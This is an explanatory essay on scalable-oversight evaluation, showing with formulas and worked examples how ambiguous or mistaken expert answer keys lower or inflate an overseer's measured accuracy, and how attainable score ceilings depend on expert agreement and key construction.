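# Correcting measured overseer accuracy when expert reference answers are ambiguous

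## What is measured when an overseer is scored against an expert's answer?

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than them. To test a method, they score the *overseer*, which is the person, model, or team of both whose judgment is being evaluated. They usually give the overseer a set of questions or pieces of AI work to judge and obtain an expert's answer to each, called the *reference answer* or key. *Measured accuracy* is the share of items on which the overseer's answer matches the key.

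Agreement with an expert is good evidence of an overseer's skill when each item has one right answer, but many items don't. Suppose an AI system writes a report on how to find memory leaks in long-running programs, and the overseer must flag every paragraph that fails to address the question. One paragraph explains how programs release memory in general. The expert flags it because anyone who asks the question already knows this. The overseer doesn't flag it because the next few paragraphs make little sense without it. Both interpretations of "address the question" are reasonable, but the disagreement is scored as the overseer's error because the overseer's answer is the one being tested.

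A *reading* is one way to interpret a question, instruction or grading criterion. An answer is *defensible* if a competent expert, on careful reflection, would accept it under some reasonable reading, and an item is *ambiguous* if it has more than one defensible answer. A *reference error* is a reference answer that no reasonable reading supports. *Defensible-answer accuracy* is the share of items on which the overseer gives any defensible answer, whether or not it matches the expert's. Researchers report measured accuracy, but they mostly want to know something closer to defensible-answer accuracy.

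### Sandwiching, and how a key replaced the expert

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed *sandwiching*, the experimental design behind much of this work. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments, using whatever help it can get from the model. For example, people who cannot code might train a model to write short functions, or people who know little physics might train it to answer long questions about physics. Everyone may one day be in their position, with a capable assistant whose work they cannot fully check, but in the experiment the more capable group can check it.

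Cotra wanted such projects to take on "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple algorithm supplies an adequate training signal. Health advice, summaries and stories are better candidates than Go, where winning or losing settles whether the play was good. Overseers are therefore scored against experts' judgment on tasks where little besides human judgment settles who is right. In translation, another of Cotra's examples, two fluent translators will often render the same paragraph differently.

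*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment on the proposal. The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 randomly sampled questions alone and a separate 100 while chatting with an assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the answer key.

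| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The human results on each task exclude one of the five participants, who scored far too high unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) to represent someone who knows less than the model. This exclusion preserves the sandwiching design, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that it makes it harder to see cases where the model's help adds nothing.

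Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later questioned what the gain shows. In *Confirmation bias*, they reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. In their first study, they gave 192 people two-option questions that few could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. With a model's help, these people scored 71%, against 75% for the model alone.

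Both experiments depend heavily on the answer key. Recchia and colleagues gave each participant four questions, chosen so that the model's initial answer matched the key on exactly three. They counted anyone who sided with the model's initial answer on the remaining question as having accepted a mistake. If that answer was defensible, the study recorded a correct judgment as a failure of oversight. In a second study, the team had domain experts verify the answers. This reduces the problem but doesn't quite remove it, since an expert can confirm that the keyed option is good without showing that the other one is bad.

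The expert row in the table also needs care, because no expert took part in the experiment. The creators of MMLU hypothesised the 90 for a committee of experts, and the 93.5 comes from earlier work in which people answered QuALITY questions without the time limit. Assisted participants scored 14.6 points below the expert estimate on MMLU, but some of that difference may reflect disagreement with a debatable answer key rather than overseer error. The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how much of the gap between unaided overseer and expert a method closes.

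In Cotra's design, experts examine the non-experts' results at the end. Bowman and colleagues left the experts out and scored answers against each dataset's labels, a simplification they called "labels in place of experts". This makes experiments much cheaper and easier to repeat, but it removes the chance for an expert to think over an unexpected answer and decide that it is fine.

Bowman and colleagues list the "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their results. Assuming that questions are unambiguous is sensible for four-option exams, though even there it does not hold perfectly. Their pilots found recurring formatting errors in MMLU, and the dataset's maintainers then fixed the most systematic of these. Participants working on QuALITY also noted that the model was less helpful when a question was more open to interpretation, such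 as one asking for a story's message. A single keyed option is also least reliable for such questions. If accuracy drops on them, the score alone cannot show whether the assistance failed or the key was too narrow.

### Open-ended work

Substituting an answer key for an expert is harder to justify when the overseer produces a document instead of a multiple-choice answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to product requirement documents, which specify what a piece of software should do. A non-expert, usually a simulated one, answered a model's questions about a website they wanted, and a model then wrote the document. The researchers used a checklist in place of an expert. To make it, they took an existing website, had language models describe its features, treated that description as what the user secretly wanted, and split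 it into separate requirements. Another model then checked how many requirements the new document met.

In one case with a real user, the request was for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads and sends timely alerts. The resulting document scored zero on two requirements, a command-line tool and an API for other programs, because the original website offered both. The zeros are fair on the study's own terms, since the user was working from the hidden description and the method was supposed to draw it out. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the document, because a competent designer could answer the same request with neither feature.

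Zhou and colleagues had people inspect the checklists, and the inspectors called only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable. This suggests that reference errors are rare, but it is almost no evidence about ambiguity, because a requirement can be reasonable even if an equally good document leaves it out. Checking for ambiguity would require finding out what else an expert would have accepted.

Using human experts does not solve the problem either. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared an AI judge's scores for long research reports with the preferences of five experts. The experts ranked reports that different AI systems had written on the same computer-science question, which yielded 600 pairwise comparisons, each with verdicts from two experts. The judge agreed with the experts only 51.6% of the time, but the experts agreed with each other only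 55.0% of the time, so an expert scored the same way would have done barely better than the judge.

Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring. The strict rule counted a pair as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner; with half credit for such cases, agreement between experts rises to 82.9%. Several of the systems were also close in quality, and when Hwang and colleagues kept only two clearly unequal ones, the experts agreed 73.1% of the time under the strict rule. Disagreement between experts does not fully explain the judge's departures from their verdicts, because the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time on comparisons where both experts gave the same verdict.

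### Three reasons for a mismatch

When an overseer's answer differs from the key, the overseer may have erred, the key may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. Measured accuracy counts all three cases as overseer errors, so it can differ from the overseer's actual accuracy.

| Overseer's answer | Key | Measured accuracy | Defensible-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible, same as key | Defensible | Credit | Credit |
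| Defensible, differs from key | Defensible | No credit | Credit |
| Defensible, differs from key | Reference error | No credit | Credit |
| Not defensible, differs from key | Either | No credit | No credit |
| Not defensible, same as key | Reference error | Credit | No credit |

In the bottom row, the overseer repeats the key's mistake and earns a point for it, which could happen if both relied on the same outdated textbook. Reference errors can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy, while ambiguity alone can only lower it. The fourth row shows that the causes can overlap, since the overseer can be wrong even when the key is wrong too.

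Hwang and colleagues sorted real disagreements in roughly this way. They took 20 reports from the questions on which the experts and the AI judge differed most, and asked the experts to review 151 disagreements about whether a passage was relevant, showing them the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their original answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective, which meant accepting the judge's answer as a viable choice. Scoring against the experts' original answers would have counted all 151 disagreements as judge errors, but the experts kept those answers only 15 to 17% of the time.

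That proportion should not be applied to other studies. The sample consisted of the worst disagreements, and some experts may have abandoned sound answers because the judge's rationale was fluent. Consistent with this, experts who had picked existing questions near their own field switched to the judge's answer more often than experts reviewing reports on questions they had written themselves, who tended instead to call the difference subjective. A switch is therefore weaker evidence of a reference error than it first appears, and how a mismatch is classified depends partly on who classifies it.

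Sometimes nobody can tell why an overseer's answer differs from the reference answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built datasets of correct and flawed solutions for oversight research in *FindTheFlaws*, including one from 319 multiple-choice medical questions. They set aside 97 of these questions (30%). The longer version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), explains that two qualified clinicians reviewed the questions, but could not tell whether they had both got a difficult question wrong, the answer key was wrong, or they were following British practice where the question assumed American practice.

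Thirty per cent is almost certainly higher than the rate among medical exam questions in general. The team had picked the questions so that an earlier GPT-4 model disagreed with the key on 80% of them, and that kind of filter selects faulty and debatable keys as well as hard questions. In the other datasets, experts passed all 190 mathematics problems as unambiguous and ready to use, and 382 of 396 science questions, but only 120 of 192 questions on Lojban. The team used only the items that passed in its own tests of AI models. This gives a cleaner key, but it also excludes any of the 97 rejected medical questions that were merely difficult, which are the ones an oversight experiment most needs.

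Researchers who want to keep such items can use three kinds of correction. They can estimate the *ceiling*, the measured accuracy expected of an overseer who makes no mistakes when the key is flawed, and compare the overseer's score with that instead of with 100%. They can use a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to adjust the observed agreement for the unreliability of the experts' own scores. Or they can change the scoring rule to give credit for any defensible answer.

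## How much does an ambiguous reference lower the score?

The drop in score depends on how many items are ambiguous and how often the overseer and the expert choose the same defensible answer. To show how these combine, we first assume that the key contains no reference errors.

Let *u* be the share of items that are ambiguous. The remaining share, 1 − *u*, is clear, meaning each item has one defensible answer. Let the overseer's defensible-answer accuracy be *V*₁ on clear items and *V*₂ on ambiguous ones.

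On a clear item the key is the only defensible answer, so an overseer who gives a defensible answer always matches it. Clear items therefore add (1 − *u*)*V*₁ to measured accuracy. On an ambiguous item, the overseer has to give a defensible answer, which happens with probability *V*₂, and it also has to be the one that the expert picked. The *match rate*, *s*, is the chance that the two answers are the same when both are defensible. Ambiguous items therefore add *uV*₂*s*, and the total is:

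measured accuracy = (1 − *u*)*V*₁ + *uV*₂*s*

Defensible-answer accuracy is the same sum without the *s*. The difference between the two accuracies, *uV*₂(1 − *s*), is the credit the overseer loses for good answers.

Suppose that 20 of 100 items are ambiguous, the overseer gives a defensible answer 90% of the time on both clear and ambiguous items, and the match rate is 0.5. The overseer gets 72 of the 80 clear items right and gives defensible answers on 18 of the 20 ambiguous items, but only 9 of those 18 match the key. Measured accuracy is therefore 81% instead of 90%, and 9 of the 19 answers marked wrong are defensible.

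That proportion depends heavily on the overseer's skill. The table keeps 20% of items ambiguous and a match rate of 0.5.

| Defensible-answer accuracy | Measured accuracy | Recorded errors per 100 items | Recorded errors that are really defensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.0% | 46.0 | 6.0 (13%) |
| 90% | 81.0% | 19.0 | 9.0 (47%) |
| 99% | 89.1% | 10.9 | 9.9 (91%) |

Ambiguity accounts for a small share of a weak overseer's recorded errors but nearly all of a very strong one's. A researcher who reads through the strong overseer's errors to learn why oversight fails will therefore mostly be reading good answers.

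The formula holds even if *V*₁ and *V*₂ differ, in either direction. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time when one option is defensible and 50% when two are. But a badly worded question may confuse people into giving answers that no reading supports.

### What determines the match rate

Take a four-option question about a story's message, where one option fits a literal reading of the story and another fits an ironic reading. Let *p* be the chance that the expert chooses the literal option. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer chooses it, given that the overseer picks one of the two defensible options. If they choose independently, they match when both read literally or both read ironically:

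*s* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The next table applies this to the overseer from the example, who is right 90% of the time in every row.

| Expert reads literally | Overseer reads literally | Match rate | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 77.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 81.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.68 | 84.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.91 | 88.3% |

When the overseer and the expert strongly favour the same reading, the loss almost disappears, even though the items are as ambiguous as before. Shared training or practice on the expert's past verdicts can produce this agreement without necessarily making the overseer any better at the task. A competent overseer from a different tradition, such as a British clinician answering questions that assume American practice, loses credit without being any worse at the task. If the instructions rule out one of the readings, the item stops being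 ambiguous and *u* falls instead.

Knowing how often the expert and the overseer each read stories literally is not enough to work out *s*. Suppose each reads half of the stories literally. If each is equally likely to choose either reading of every story, the match rate is 0.5. If they agree on which stories call for a literal reading, and each follows that view 90% of the time, the match rate is 0.82.

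A correct answer can also fail to match the reference for reasons unrelated to how the question is read. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) includes an audit of multiple-choice questions about software engineering. In one question, options A and C are both "I need to run the script again", but the key accepts only A. Anyone who knows the answer and picks between the two at random has a 50% chance of matching the key.

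Direct measurements of the match rate are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested twelve language models on 3,076 medical questions. On 107 questions, no model matched the published answer key, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. An AI auditor then checked the keys without seeing the models' answers, and an AI reviewer told to defend the keys re-examined every objection the auditor raised. The reviewer also rejected the key for 59 of the 94 questions, and in 45 cases its own answer was the models' shared answer.

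Overseers can agree on a reading that differs from the answer key's. A majority vote among them would then repeat the popular answer and again be marked wrong. The auditor, the reviewer and the overseers are all language models, so they may also share mistakes, and no clinician has resolved the disagreement.

Across the whole audit, 125 complaints were upheld on review. Two of the DeepSeek models each scored 86.83% on all 3,076 questions. After Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the 125 questions, the models scored 89.87% and 89.56%, which implies that they had matched only 19 (15%) and 28 (22%) of the doubtful keys. These percentages are too low to use as general match rates, since 65 of the 125 questions were included in the audit because every model had missed them, and some of the keys were wrong rather than ambiguous.

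### When the key is wrong

Reference errors add another term, because an overseer can earn credit on a wrongly keyed item only by repeating the key's mistake. Let *e* be the share of items whose key is not defensible, and let *u* now cover only ambiguous items with a defensible key. If *V*₃ is defensible-answer accuracy on the wrongly keyed items, and *m* is the chance that a mistaken overseer gives the key's answer, then:

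measured accuracy = (1 − *u* − *e*)*V*₁ + *uV*₂*s* + *e*(1 − *V*₃)*m*

If 5% of the keys in the earlier example are wrong, an overseer who is still right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes fall evenly on three wrong options, scores 76.7% instead of 81%. A second overseer does equally well on the other items but shares the expert's misconceptions. On the wrongly keyed items, this overseer is right only 20% of the time and otherwise repeats the key's mistake. The second overseer has lower defensible-answer accuracy than the first (86.5% against 90%) but higher measured accuracy (80.5% against 76.7%).

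An overseer could easily make the same mistake as the answer key. For example, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes mathematics keys that treat depreciation or percentage growth at a constant rate as linear.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for diagnostic tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a fifth of patients have the disease and the reference test detects only half of them but gives no false positives. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 are infected. The reference test finds 100 of them, and the new test finds 160. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test finds 80 of the reference's 100, so its measured sensitivity matches its true sensitivity of 80%. If they tend to miss the same patients (a correlation of 0.4), the new test finds 96 of those 100 and only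 64 of the other 100. Its measured sensitivity rises to 96%, even though it still finds 160 infected patients.

Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, report that one commercial AI system for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-ray, but 47.9% against specialists using three-dimensional scans. The reference for such systems usually comes from a dentist who looks at the same X-ray as the AI, so both can miss what the X-ray doesn't show. Differences between the two evaluations may also explain part of the gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary rightly refuse to turn such figures into a correction factor, because the score alone cannot show how far the system and the dentist miss the same things.

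Wrong keys may still be rarer than ambiguous ones. Of the 125 doubtful keys in the audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the AI auditor classed 22 as wrong, 3 as outdated, and 63 as ambiguous or flawed. For the other 37, it found an alternative answer that was equally defensible. The 63 include questions that are flawed but don't have two good answers, such as those that refer to a missing picture.

### Items with only two options

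Many oversight tasks ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a paragraph is relevant, a solution contains a flaw, or a response meets a criterion. If such an item is ambiguous, both possible answers are defensible. *V*₂ is then 1 for everybody, including people who never read the item, so the item cannot reveal any error.

Measured accuracy becomes (1 − *u*)*V*₁ + *us*, where *u* is the share of ambiguous items, *V*₁ is accuracy on the clear items, and *s* is the match rate on the ambiguous ones. With 20% of items ambiguous, 90% accuracy on the clear ones and a match rate of 0.5, measured accuracy is 82% and defensible-answer accuracy is 92%. Both differ from the overseer's 90% accuracy on the clear items, which are the only ones it could get wrong. An overseer that flips a coin shows the problem more clearly. Its measured accuracy is 50%, as it should be, but its defensible-answer accuracy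 is 60%, because any answer counts as correct on a fifth of the items.

Overseers can of course reach a defensible verdict for a terrible reason. On a two-option item, only their explanation could show this.

Wrong keys also have a different effect here. If a two-option item is clear but its key is wrong, anyone who disagrees with the key is right, and anyone who answers incorrectly must choose the same option as the key, so *m* is 1.

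### How common are ambiguous items?

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, provides the largest body of evidence on expert disagreement about AI outputs. Physicians judged whether an AI response met a written criterion, such as seeking missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

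Little of the disagreement comes from some graders being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Adding HealthBench's labels for the theme and type of each case barely changed the residual.

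The residual, 81.8% of the variation, includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement over particular cases, though Borgohain and Mariathas largely treat it as disagreement alone. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so if one response meets a criterion, another fails it, and every physician agrees about both, that difference also ends up in the residual. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the chance that two graders differ, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for around 60% of the variation, and real differences between cases make up about a quarter of the residual.

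In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty, and these tags give a more useful result. Disagreement was 13.2% on prompts without uncertainty, 13.4% on prompts where the only uncertainty was genuinely medical, and 28.0% on prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording.

This may be because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can still agree on whether a response admits it. Consistent with this explanation, disagreement was lowest (19.2%) in the part of the benchmark on hedging and highest (30.0%) in the part on seeking context. For scoring overseers, this means an uncertain subject does not by itself make an item ambiguous. It seems to matter more whether the item omits something that readers can reasonably fill in differently. However, the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other sources.

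#### Why the disagreement rate is not *u*

None of these percentages is an estimate of *u*. Two physicians can disagree because a case is ambiguous, or because one of them slipped. They can also agree on an ambiguous case because both happened to choose the same defensible answer. Suppose that each physician slips on a share *ε* of clear cases, independently of the other, and that two physicians give the same answer on an ambiguous case with probability *t*. Then:

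disagreement rate = (1 − *u*) × 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) + *u*(1 − *t*)

Each row of the following table produces exactly the 22.5% that HealthBench shows.

| Slips on clear cases | Chance that two physicians agree on an ambiguous case | Share of ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | Any | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 32% |
| 0% | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0% | 0.7 | 75% |

The data don't show whether physicians disagreed because a case was ambiguous or because one of them slipped. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements are one against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't measure how often they contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are close to that inconsistent on HealthBench, slips could explain much of the disagreement.

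Under strong assumptions, we can use the tags to guess how many cases are ambiguous. If every disagreement on the prompts without uncertainty is a slip, each physician slips about 7% of the time. If slips are equally common on prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording, and physicians split evenly on ambiguous cases, then about 40% of the cases in that group are ambiguous. The first assumption is unsafe because the tags describe the prompt and not the criterion, which can be vague even when the prompt is clear. The second is unsafe because people may well slip more when they lack context.

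In a dental study that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two specialists read 1,717 X-rays and disagreed on 22% of teeth, almost the same rate as in HealthBench. But a tooth either has the disease or it doesn't. If the question is whether it has the disease, rather than what the X-ray shows, *u* is close to zero and at least one specialist was wrong each time they disagreed.

Experts also disagree on items that are hard but unambiguous. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, showed six dermatologists 190 images of skin lesions that neural networks had consistently misclassified, along with 80 that the networks had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the dermatologists was 0.275 on the difficult images and 0.456 on the others. Some of the difficult images were blurred, and a dermatologist who mistakes a melanoma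 for a mole in a blurred photograph has still made an error, though an understandable one.

Separating slips from real ambiguity requires going back to the people who disagreed. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained each choice. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. They had originally given an average of 1.76 different labels per item. The average was 1.50 without labels that annotators had given but no longer supported, and 1.28 with only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators found convincing.

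If every item had only one right label, the average would be 1. About a third of the surplus above 1 disappeared when annotators withdrew their own mistakes, and nearly two-thirds disappeared when their colleagues decided which labels were mistakes. The items came from a collection that researchers had chosen for earlier disagreement, and reading other people's explanations may have led some annotators to abandon sound labels. Even so, the exercise suggests that mistakes and ambiguity are both common, and that the balance between them depends on who judges the labels.

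#### Estimates from other benchmarks

Audits of questions and answer keys give a wide range of figures. *A²Search* (2025) automatically estimates the share of questions with valid alternative answers in seven sets of factual questions. The estimates range from 7.0% for TriviaQA to 19.7% for MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The method may have missed some alternatives, because it could detect only those that at least one of five language models produced, and its automatic check of the evidence can also accept invalid ones.

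In *Before They Can Solve*, 43.2% of the 1,682 software-engineering questions had no uniquely correct key, a figure that includes wrong keys as well as ambiguous items. By contrast, the 125 doubtful keys in the medical audit make up 4% of all the questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used. The auditor mostly examined questions that the models had missed or disagreed on, and found no fault in a random 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly. However, 60 is a small sample, and an auditor that shares the key's interpretation of a question may miss another one.

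Experts can dispute many reference answers even when the questions are written carefully. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, required contributors to submit precise, unambiguous questions with answers that other experts would accept. Experts still disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers. In biology, chemistry and health the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one reviewer's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed. These rates again combine wrong reference answers, ambiguity and reviewers' own mistakes. The organisers had also kept only questions that leading AI models failed, which tends to raise the share of bad reference answers.

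If 7.0% to 19.7% of items are ambiguous and an overseer is right on 90% of them, a match rate of 0.5 lowers the score by 3 to 9 percentage points. A match rate of 0.9 lowers it by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. An audit that counts ambiguous items but doesn't measure the match rate therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the score is distorted.

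## What is the highest score an overseer could have reached?

When an answer key is flawed or ambiguous, even an overseer who makes no mistakes will usually score below 100%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) estimated this shortfall for their experiment on *debate*, an oversight method in which two experts argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. The questions came from QuALITY, the set of story questions that Bowman and colleagues also used.

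The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Each question had two options: the keyed answer and the wrong option that earlier readers had most often named as the best distractor. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert in *consultancy*, where the expert had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong option. Judges matched the key in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

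After each debate, the debaters rated the keyed answer on a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct), where 3 meant totally ambiguous or arguable. They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Michael and colleagues counted each 3 as a 50% chance of a correct answer and estimated an upper bound of about 92.5% (the rounded percentages give 92%). By this estimate, debate fell 8.5 points short of the highest attainable score, rather than 16 points short of 100%.

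It is surprising that 13% of the keys looked arguable or wrong, because Michael and colleagues had already filtered the questions. They kept only those for which every earlier reader with unlimited time had chosen the key's answer. There were three such readers for 59% of the questions and five for the rest.

The true bound may well be higher than 92.5%. Judges were told to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and they earned points according to the probability they gave that answer. People can often guess what a question writer had in mind even when the story doesn't settle the question or the writer was wrong. This is why Michael and colleagues think the bound may be too low. If a perfect judge could guess the intended answer to 80% of the arguable questions instead of 50%, the bound would be about 95%.

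The filter is also evidence that 50% is too low. If readers split evenly on a question, all three would match the key only one time in eight, and all five only one time in 32. Before the filter, readers with unlimited time matched 89% of the keys in this harder part of QuALITY, so they could have split evenly on at most about 22% of the questions. By this rough calculation, they split evenly on no more than about 3% of the questions that passed the filter. So most of the 10% that debaters called arguable must have been questions where readers could tell which answer the writer wanted.

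The judges' mistakes also suggest that the bound is higher than 92.5%. If it were 92.5%, even perfect judges should have been marked wrong in about 11 or 12 of the 154 debates because of flawed or arguable questions. Michael and colleagues examined the 24 debates that judges got wrong and attributed only three to a bad question. Two more depended on slight differences in meaning, and one had an answer that the story only implied. Even if the question was at fault in all six, that lowered the judges' accuracy by 4 points, which is less than the expected 7.5. The question may also have been ambiguous in some of the four debates where, according to the researchers, the judge misinterpreted it.

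The bound could be too high because the debaters rated each key after seeing which answer was official, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

### Three different ceilings

The 92.5% ceiling depends on how often we assume a perfect overseer would match an ambiguous reference answer. Other assumptions give different ceilings, and researchers often confuse these ceilings.

Suppose one expert writes the answer key for 100 two-option items. Experts are unanimous on 70 of them. On another 20, 60% of experts favour one answer and 40% the other, and on the last 10 they split evenly. Both answers are defensible on all 30 contested items. The table shows how many of the key's answers each of three overseers would match on average.

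| Overseer | 70 clear items | 20 items split 60/40 | 10 items split 50/50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as a second expert would | 70 | 10.4 | 5 | 85.4 |
| Always gives the most common expert answer | 70 | 12 | 5 | 87 |
| Works out how the key-writer read each item | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The 10.4 comes from the earlier match-rate formula with *p* and *q* both at 0.6, which gives 0.52.

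All of these overseers give only defensible answers. They differ only in how often they match the key on the 30 contested items. The match rate is 0.51 for the second expert, 0.57 for the overseer who gives the common answer, and 1 for the one who always picks the key-writer's answer. An overseer who always gave the less common answer would score 83, also without making any mistakes.

If the overseer can't know who wrote the key, its best policy is to give the most common expert answer, so the ceiling is 87%. A second expert can't be expected to beat that policy on any set of items, because their chance of matching the key on each item is an average of the shares of experts who give each answer, and an average can't exceed the largest share.

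Overseers can score above 87% if they are able to learn the key-writer's habits. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate, partly to let them adjust their strategy. They also told everyone how the dataset was made, because judging an ambiguous question meant working out what its writer had in mind. They point out that this would not help an AI system answer a real user, who has their own reasons for asking.

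The ceiling also depends on how many experts set the key. In the example, an overseer who always gives the common answer scores 88% when the key is the majority vote of three experts. The score rises to just under 90% with nine experts and approaches 95% with a very large panel, because the vote on a 60/40 item then almost always goes the same way. A larger panel only makes the key easier to predict; the items are as ambiguous as before, and the minority's answer is still defensible.

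When ratings are averaged, the highest possible score also depends on the number of ratings per item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's scores for how safe a street looks with people's ratings of the same images. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the highest correlation that could be expected of any model was 0.737. The same data imply a maximum of about 0.37 with one rating per image. The model reached 0.262, so noisy ratings explain only some of its shortfall from a perfect correlation.

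#### A model that passed the supposed limit

Neurologists who classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs) as normal or abnormal typically agree on 82 to 88% of them. *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (2023) reports that earlier researchers thought classifiers with about 86% accuracy were close to the theoretical optimum, based partly on agreement between only two neurologists. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues later reached 99.0% on the same benchmark in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024).

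Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations. A panel had agreed on the benchmark's labels, and a model can learn to reproduce the judgment of one rater or team, even where other experts would disagree. But the benchmark's curators also hand-picked the recordings, and they report that their test labels match the original clinicians' reports in every case. Perhaps few of the recordings were ambiguous, in which case the 82 to 88% range never applied to them. On a larger, less selective collection with labels extracted from ordinary clinical reports, the best average accuracy was about 87%.

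The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but either alone would make the old limit wrong. An agreement rate measures how often particular experts agree on particular items, and it can mislead when researchers apply it to another set.

### Does agreement between experts cap the score?

Researchers who study language have long treated agreement between annotators as the highest score a system can reach. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) argued for this view in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. They trained classifiers on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The Polish classifier levelled off at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets, just under the annotators' agreement of 0.571. The Slovenian classifier stopped at 0.459, just under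 its annotators' agreement of 0.485.

In Bulgarian and German, the classifier scored higher than the annotators' agreement, contrary to the hypothesis. The Bulgarian classifier peaked at 0.378, compared with agreement of 0.367. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that agreement below about 0.4 is a poor guide to the difficulty of the task and shouldn't be used to estimate the limit. This excludes the cases that count most against the hypothesis, since a more consistent classifier has the most room to outscore annotators when they are inconsistent.

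Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), looked for the origin of the idea that agreement between annotators is the upper limit on a machine's performance. They quote six papers that state it, but neither they nor a professional literature-search service could find a source that establishes it. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above the annotators' agreement. *Development of Sleep State Trend (SST)* (2022) describes agreement of 0.71 between experts on newborns' sleep states as the upper limit of achievable performance, but reports agreement of 0.76 between its classifier and the experts.

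*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item has a number *x*, and two simulated annotators independently label it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). They usually agree when *x* is far from zero and often disagree when it is close. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.35 between the annotators and a model trained on 1,000 of their labels, but only 0.16 between the two annotators.

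The model does better because it learns which label is more likely and always gives that one, while the annotators sometimes give the other. An overseer who always gives the most common expert answer has the same advantage over a second expert. The calculations behind the 87 and the 85.4 in the earlier example predict kappas of 0.35 and 0.17 for this simulation, almost exactly what Richie and colleagues found.

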